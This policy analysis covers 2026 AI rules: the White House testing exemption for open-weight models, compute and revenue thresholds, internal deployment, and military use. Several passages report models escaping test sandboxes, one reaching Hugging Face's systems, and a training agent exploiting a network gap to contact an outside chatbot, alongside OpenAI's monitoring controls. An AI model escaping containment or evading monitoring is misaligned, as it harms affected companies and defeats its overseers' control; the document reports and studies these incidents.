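The testing programme comes from an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the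 government choose together.

A draft from May allowed a 90-day window, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order does not mention open weights, but it says its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing such models.

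The exclusion appeared in the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August. The framework defines a covered model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security. Axios reports that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. While the government tests a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

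Lobbying probably helped produce the exclusion. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign mainly opposed restrictions on Chinese open models, which people in the administration had discussed as retaliation for alleged distillation.

On 24 July more than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. The letter opposes bans and "premature restrictions" but does not specifically address a 30-day test, so it is poor evidence of how much its signatories would mind one.

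The exclusion was uncertain from the start. At the same meetings on 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to the Daily Signal (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua similarly reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review if their abilities improved sharply. Nine days later, WIRED reported a plan to include open models once they reach the frontier, according to a summary by PYMNTS. The public still can't check whether the White House carried out that plan. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

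### Does the exemption reward publishing?

The claim that the testing exemption draws developers towards open weights depends on four premises:

1. The government would want to test the model if it stayed closed.
2. Publishing the weights would avoid the test.
3. Avoiding the test is worth more to the developer than what it gives up by publishing.
4. The developer would otherwise have kept the weights private.

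Few developers have a model that the government would want to test. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. A company whose closed model is too weak to be covered gains nothing from the exemption.

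On 4 August, a developer could avoid the test by publishing a model's weights, but a developer planning its next release couldn't count on that for long. The reported change would also remove nearly all of this incentive to publish. If the programme covers both open and closed frontier models, a developer can't avoid the test by switching from one to the other.

Whether avoiding the test is worth the cost of publishing is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that a closed model earns steady revenue for six months before competitors overtake it, and that the test delays its launch by one month. The developer loses a sixth of the revenue. Publishing is the cheaper choice only if it would cost the developer less than that, or about 17%. In general, with a delay of *d* months and a product life of *L* months, the developer gains by publishing only if

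share of revenue lost by publishing < *d*/*L*

The 90 days in the May draft would have raised this break-even share to about 50%, and the 14 days that some companies wanted would have lowered it to 8%. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would probably lose much more than 17% by publishing it, because any cloud provider could then sell the same model.

The real delay could be shorter or longer than a month. A federal test adds less delay if it overlaps with testing that already happens before launch. Anthropic says the US government and outside testers examined Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted organisations and said it expected wider availability within weeks. It did so under pressure from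 the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). If the whole process takes two months, the break-even share is a third.

The limit on employees' access may hurt a leading developer more. These companies often use their newest model to write code and do research, so losing it for a month could also slow work on the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that many earlier proposals failed to address internal use, so this part of the framework may be worth having even if companies dislike it.

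A developer that wants to avoid the test can also decline it, which costs much less than giving away a model. Industry executives told Ramkumar that this would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged after a release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme "voluntary" in name only, and the order against Anthropic makes that claim hard to dismiss. Even so, a 10% chance of another such order causing a two-month shutdown is equivalent to about six more days of delay, which raises the break-even share only from 17% to 20%.

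Publishing the weights might not protect a company from retaliation either. If the administration feared a model's hacking abilities and the developer put the weights online to avoid a test, officials could hardly recall the model, but they could punish the company through its government contracts or its next release.

The exemption may even discourage companies from publishing weights, if customers such as banks prefer closed models with a government seal of approval. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could voluntarily submit a model for testing.

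The government's seal is probably worth little so far, because outsiders don't know what it certifies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They complained that the largest developers knew the rules while smaller and open-source companies had mostly missed the briefings. Not knowing the rules puts open developers at a disadvantage whether or not customers value the seal.

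### What developers did

Neither the export-control exemption nor the testing exemption has been shown to move developers from closed to open-weight models. No developer has publicly given either one as its reason for releasing the weights of a model it had planned to keep closed.

Meta comes closest to an example of a developer switching to open weights because of the exemption. It released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July and, by the middle of August, planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The timing, in the weeks around the exemption, is consistent with such a switch, but MacCarthy, who criticises the exemption and uses Meta as the main example, does not claim that the exemption caused the plan.

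There are good reasons to doubt that the testing exemption led Meta to publish its model's weights. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years before anyone proposed the tests, and the tests may not have covered Meta even if its model had been closed. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving a model away. But because it has so little to lose, it might respond to even a small regulatory advantage, which makes it the developer to watch if the government ever does want to test its models. Internal documents, or a public plan for Muse Spark 1.2 from before August, would settle the question.

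OpenAI had far more reason to avoid the tests, but it did not use the open-weight exemption to do so. It restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 in June and, according to Ramkumar, delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework. OpenAI has released open-weight models, but it did so in August 2025, a year before the exemption existed, and they were less capable than the models it sold. OpenAI also signed a letter in favour of open weights, but a company can easily do that while keeping its best product closed.

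After June, Anthropic had the strongest motive of any developer to publish its weights. It had just lost two models to an order that could not have applied to published weights, yet it worked to have the order lifted and kept its models closed. Its choice is weak evidence of what a less cautious developer would do, because Anthropic is only one company and has long worried about the misuse of open models.

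Nvidia was already a leading American developer of open models, so it had nothing to change in response to the exemption. It also has an unusually clear commercial motive for releasing them. Models and chips are complements, meaning that people use them together, and a company that sells one complement benefits when the other becomes cheap. Free models increase demand for the chips that run them, which Nvidia sells. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes this as a familiar business strategy.

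The American tests can't have caused the Chinese developers to migrate, because the tests never covered them. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing weights well before August 2026. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, partly attributes this to China's usual policy of aggressive exports. A developer that is behind the leaders may also win foreign users more easily with a free model than a paid one.

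If testing delayed American closed models, some customers might switch to Chinese open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese companies a "boost". The administration has considered separate measures against Chinese models, including one that would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

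The Trump administration supports open weights, which makes any later increase in American releases harder to interpret. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios was already speaking against export controls on open models in August 2025. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* describes the exclusion as a possible sign that officials want more of these models from American companies. If more appear, subsidies, official encouragement and competition with China could each explain the increase as well as the lack of a test could.

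### Whether publishing without a test is dangerous

Migration would do harm only if an untested open release is riskier than a tested closed one. Critics' one very strong argument is that a release can't be undone. Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable in an evening, but it couldn't do the same with a model on thousands of private computers. Even the open letter describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".

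MacCarthy adds that publishing weights is a business decision and doesn't make the model safer. During cybersecurity testing, Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. It would be odd to examine that closed model but skip its successor because the successor is open. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

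Defenders reply that a test designed for closed models would not work on open ones. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli argues that the developer of a closed model controls one version of it, while users of an open model soon produce thousands. A federal test of an open model could therefore be out of date within days and still give people false confidence. Oktenli would rather test the systems people run, including their tools and network access.

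This is a good objection to testing safeguards, which users can strip out of an open model, sometimes in minutes, but a much weaker one to testing capabilities. The classified benchmark measures how well a model can hack. If the original model can break into a well-defended network, users who modify it start with that ability, and the government would want to know before the weights go online. Testing before release is arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because officials can still restrict a closed model after release.

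Defenders also point out that outsiders can study an open model and build defences with it, and that hospitals or power companies can run one without sending sensitive data to a supplier. A month's test would only postpone these benefits. They are a stronger argument against a ban, but a test with no power to block a release would accomplish little. MacCarthy accepts that reviews need bans to back them up, and suggests enforcing the bans through large cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. That would stop most businesses from using a dangerous model, but would be less effective against criminals or foreign governments that already had a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints.

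Competition with China is the defenders' other main concern. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would mostly lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. A voluntary test is much less severe than a shutdown, but it would apply only to American open developers. A month's delay could lose them some users to Chinese companies, which release strong free models every few months. Small developers would also find the security requirements harder to meet than Meta or Nvidia would. Limiting the test to frontier open models, as the White House reportedly planned, would exempt most small developers.

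## Exemptions for small developers and smaller models

Small developers seem safer to exempt than open ones, because few of them can afford to train a model that the government would want to test. Laws on advanced AI define "small" by the model's training compute or by the company's revenue or spending, but a developer can sometimes build a very capable model while staying below the threshold.

### Where each law draws the line

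Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure of staying exempt.

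The American thresholds are more rigid. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training a model above 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about new frontier models, whatever their revenue. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that has never crossed the compute threshold is exempt regardless of its revenue.

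New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Later amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. An exemption for universities matters little at this scale, because Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million, which is more than almost any university would spend on one model.

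The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a spending test. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. "Very large" developers must also hire a licensed organisation to assess their risks continuously, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

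Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stricter proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a licensing system for advanced models and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, as placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The paper reports no size threshold for either.

| Rule | Model test | Company test | Main duties |
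|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate smaller models | None | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | None | Report incidents, publish basic information |
| SB 53, large developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | Also publish a safety framework |
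| RAISE Act as amended, large developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | Similar to SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also continuous outside assessment |
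| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" models, no figure reported | None reported | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, no figure reported | None reported | Government tests before internal use or release |

The July text of FRONTIER lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper chips bring harmless small companies over the thresholds. But better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

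### How models improve below a compute line

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the EU's threshold in a little over three. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models each year, even if no developer tried to avoid it.

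Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing an existing model can also cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. That looks generous for distillation, because some of their examples show only that the distilled model was smaller than the one it learned from, not that it performed as well. Among models of equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones. At that rate, a model that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP would need 4 × 10^25, below the American thresholds but still above the EU's.

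A developer could also train a large model, keep it private, and sell only a smaller one distilled from it. SB 53 partly deals with this, because training the large model makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. A company that distils somebody else's model doesn't become a frontier developer by doing so. New York's 2025 bill went further and covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

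Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model does each time someone uses it. A model can use more inference by making many attempts at a problem, or reasoning at length, before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

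Here is how that would work for a model that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training:

1. The developer trains a smaller model with 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of the American threshold and 10% of the EU's.
2. A model of that size normally needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, a short piece of text. This amount grows with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would have needed about 10^12.
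3. To match the larger model, the smaller one uses 100 to 1,000 times its normal inference, or 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP for each token of its final answer.
4. The developer saves almost 10^26 FLOP in training, but each answer takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as it would have taken with the larger model.

If a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long, the extra inference uses up the whole saving after 1 to 11 billion answers. A chatbot with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number in 1 to 11 days, but a user who needs only a million answers would use up at most 0.1% of the saving. Extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training in a mass-market product. It is a very good substitute when someone needs answers to a few valuable questions, such as where to find the flaws in a bank's software, and many dangerous uses are of this kind.

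The estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute is rough, because it comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure it. In some of them, a model generated many answers and the researchers kept the best, which works well only when someone can check the answers. Still, OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that the problem is real. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and that it probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

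### Looking for bunching

At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's public database contained about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and none with more than 10^26, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A US executive order had required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP since October 2023, so the absence of such models could look like an attempt to avoid reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP later that year.

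Ordinary growth explains this better. Training runs had been getting larger for years but had not yet reached 10^26. Developers also have to arrange the chips and electricity for such a run long in advance, so the first companies to exceed that threshold in 2025 had probably planned to do so while the order was still in force.

Public data aren't good enough to test properly for bunching. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to move a model from 7 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^26. The 2024 counts are useful mainly as a baseline, because they predate the rules that matter most now. The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

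Any bunching will probably come from developers already close to the threshold, as with the French firms near 50 employees. Under the scaling rule Pistillo and Villalobos use, a model's prediction error falls by 2% when training compute rises by 14.4%. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it to 10^26 and accept an error about 1.4% higher, which customers might never notice. A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to accept an error about 41% higher to get down to 10^26.

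Developers also use less training compute for reasons unrelated to regulation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because improving a smaller model after its initial training gave better returns. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the executive order was revoked and before SB 53 became law, so no American threshold was in force. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, judging by its published size and the amount of text it was trained on. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek was short of chips and the EU's duties would not apply for months. Future efficient models could cluster below a threshold for the same reasons.

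### Strong models from companies with little revenue

AI companies often spend investors' money for years before they sell much, so revenue is a poor measure of how capable their models are. At the start of 2024, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $100 million, but its Claude 3 models, released that March, were among the best in the world. If SB 53's revenue threshold had existed then, Anthropic would have been below it.

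Some Chinese developers are in a similar position now. Z.AI, whose GLM models are among the stronger open-weight ones, reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024. Its revenue could have grown tenfold in 2025 and still been below $500 million. Even California's basic duties apply to it only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a more extreme case. It said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it may have no sales for years. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the company's value at $32 billion and suggests that FRONTIER's spending test would bring companies like it into the heavier tiers. That is true of a company with modest revenue, but the July text requires both revenue and spending, so a company with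 no revenue would stay out of those tiers however much it spent.

These companies show that the revenue threshold exempts some capable developers, but they aren't evidence that development moved because of it. Anthropic and Z.AI were small because they were young, and SSI was founded more than a year before SB 53 became law. Evidence of movement would be a team that left a covered company and cited that company's legal duties as the reason, or a developer that held back sales to stay below $500 million, which would be an expensive way to avoid publishing a safety framework.

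### Measuring the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would base coverage on the company alone. Their example law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no revenue test, so SSI would be covered if it spent enough.

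They mainly argue that training compute is becoming hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether failed training runs count, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release or a small model whose design came from a larger, covered one. A developer has a reason to interpret each of these points in its own favour, and regulators would have to investigate its training to check. A compute threshold would also exempt a hundred small models working as a team, although together they might be as dangerous as one large model.

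Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal its research secrets, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule that covers the whole company can address these risks more easily than one that covers particular models.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other ways to measure models, including benchmark scores and the number of users. Benchmark scores come closer to measuring what regulators care about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one.

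A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Relabelling research may be harder to catch, because their sample definition depends partly on the research's aim. A company spending close to $1 billion could describe some of its research as ordinary product development.

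The July text of FRONTIER makes this harder by counting spending however a company's accountants classify it. But it also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below a threshold could stay there by doing less safety testing, which is the opposite of what the bill is for.

Who is exempt also depends on how a law combines its tests. FRONTIER's heavier duties apply only to developers above all three of its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, so a developer below any one of them avoids those duties. If exceeding either the compute or the spending threshold were enough, the duties would cover efficient companies with large budgets as well as companies that train one enormous model, but they would also cover some companies that pose little risk.

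Supporters of size thresholds reply that small developers rarely reach the frontier. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of FRONTIER, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The evidence so far mostly supports their view. In early 2025, Caputo expected many more companies to produce frontier models if reasoning methods replaced ever-larger training runs (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). But in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* still counted only about five frontier labs.

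The reply is weaker if models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Chinese developers have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average. An exempt developer equally far behind would reach any given level of danger about seven months after the leaders, and would have fewer duties when it did. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based rule could miss such developers and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier developers' models.

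## Military work and models kept in-house

A leading developer can't use an exemption for small companies, but it can keep its strongest model for its own staff or build one for a military. Most AI rules apply only lightly, or not at all, to internal and military models. Outsiders also see very little of this work, so anyone trying to tell whether development has moved there has to rely on what companies and defence ministries choose to disclose.

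### What the law requires of in-house models

In January 2026 Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT compared how four laws and bills treat internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* covers the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps:

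1. **Scope.** The laws often leave it unclear whether in-house use triggers any duties.
2. **Timing.** Companies assess a model at fixed points, or when they decide it has changed enough, but they can modify an in-house model every day.
3. **Information.** Regulators can't find out for themselves which in-house models exist or what those models can do.

| Law | In-house use | What regulators learn | What they can miss |
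|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably covered if it happens in the EU | A general safety framework and serious incidents | Detailed model reports, which are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Covered for large developers | Risk summaries every quarter, serious incidents within 15 days | Test results, and developers they don't know about |
| RAISE Act | Covered for large developers with a link to New York | Risk summaries every quarter, serious incidents within 72 hours, a register of developers | Test results |
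| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers must hand over material on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment starts at release | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask | Any developer they don't think to ask |

The second gap arises when a company changes a model after assessing it. For example, a company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it has no new duty to disclose anything until its next quarterly summary. That summary gives the company's own account of the risks, which neither state can verify.

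SB 53 and RAISE also require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. It could mean the number of employees using the model, the amount of computing power, or how far the company relies on the results. Use can be extensive by one of these measures and not by another. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which took a lot of computing power but might have involved only a handful of staff. The ambiguity matters less for the quarterly summaries, which the laws require however much a company uses its models.

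OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, suggests that developers read these duties narrowly. It applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". For internal deployment, it covers only the risk that a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 lists that as one example of the risks of internal use, so the framework looks narrower than the law. OpenAI says it also has a separate safety framework that sometimes goes beyond its legal duties.

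### The research exclusion in Europe

Kwon and Casper conclude that in-house use within the EU ends the EU AI Act's exemption for work done before launch, because putting a system into service includes the developer's own use of it. They also argue that the exemption for scientific research should protect only systems built for science, such as a model that safety researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. A model that speeds up a company's commercial development would not qualify.

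That reading fits the words "sole purpose" well, since a company that uses a model to build its next product has a commercial purpose. But no court has tested it. Kwon and Casper take much of the argument from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* also sets out the case for limiting or rejecting the argument.

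The argument is weaker for models than for systems. The Act's duties for a general-purpose model begin when the provider places it on the market, and it isn't clear that in-house use counts. Kwon and Casper rely on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim that automated research fits this exception, though a regulator could answer that a model which writes most of the code for the next product is essential to that product.

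Where a system is used may matter more than any of this. The Act covers a company's own use of a system in the EU, but the leading American developers do most of their research in California. Unless they later sell a model in Europe, European officials may have little authority over it.

### What developers were keeping in-house in 2026

The best public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

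That figure partly reflects unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An estimate based only on public models would therefore have understated how fast the company was progressing.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have advanced at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without it. Including models from every developer lowers the measured speed-up to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. AI still needed people for the most important parts of training. Anthropic's chief executive had said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, but writing code is only part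 of research.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR got far better access than any regulator is known to have had, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

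Anthropic's own reports show why summaries can be a poor substitute for data:

- **February 2026.** The company reported a very low risk that its models would automate research in a catastrophic way. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".
- **August 2026.** The public version of the next report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. "Less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but "about two" would have told readers more.

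In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A state official who received only a summary could not have raised that possibility.

### An accident with a model that was never for sale

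In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep it offline during a cybersecurity test. It got into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at the download site Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A law that applies only after a model is released would never have covered this one, although it harmed another company. SB 53 covers in-house incidents too, but it might not count a break-in that injured nobody, because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

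OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI checks whether it tries to get around security limits and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it behaves. These checks matter because staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI says it monitors everything its frontier models produce during internal deployment.

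The controls have detected at least one failure. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

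In-house work at OpenAI is therefore under more supervision than it was in July, without any new law. But the company wrote these rules and can relax them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. None of the four laws that Kwon and Casper compare requires this. Outside checks are also expanding by agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, including METR, that began examining the company's models and safeguards in November.

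### Why companies hold models back

The existence of stronger unreleased models does not by itself show that AI rules have pushed development in-house. Every model spends some time in-house before launch, and companies held models back long before any law gave them a reason to. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, when no AI law covered it. The company spent much of the time in between on safety testing.

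A developer can also keep using a model in-house after releasing it, so a company that withholds a model to avoid legal duties loses the sales and saves only the cost of compliance. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month, compliance work costing $10 million would equal less than a day of sales. Withholding a model that would sell well becomes the better choice only if legal duties would considerably delay or restrict its launch.

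Competition is a more convincing reason for withholding a model. A company that releases its best model gives rivals a tool for their own research, and they may try to copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting evidence, describing its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same motive could easily apply to withholding models.

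Companies also keep some models in-house because they are too expensive to run for millions of customers but still worthwhile for a few hundred researchers. A company may then use the large model to train a smaller one and sell that. Companies would do this even without regulation.

Safety concerns have delayed at least one launch. In August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model, Astra, for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was worried that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, so a voluntary commitment can also give a company a legal reason to wait.

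The evidence is better for government pressure than for written law. In June, government pressure kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's models from the general public. But these restrictions lasted only weeks, and the order to Anthropic also restricted in-house use by barring its foreign employees from the models. The White House's testing framework likewise limits employees' access while the government examines a model.

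A better test would compare how long covered and exempt developers take to release a model after training ends, before and after a rule takes effect. Companies rarely publish the date on which training ended, so outsiders can't run this test yet. It will become more important if Congress requires approval before release. If a company normally keeps a model in-house for three months and approval adds another three, it has twice as long to use the model for research before the public sees it, and its lead over competitors could grow.

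### How developers came round to military work

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models also forbade military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. That month Anthropic began offering its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

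OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Anthropic then disagreed with its customer, the Pentagon, which wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use of an AI model. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* says the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials denied having such plans and said a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations they could carry out.

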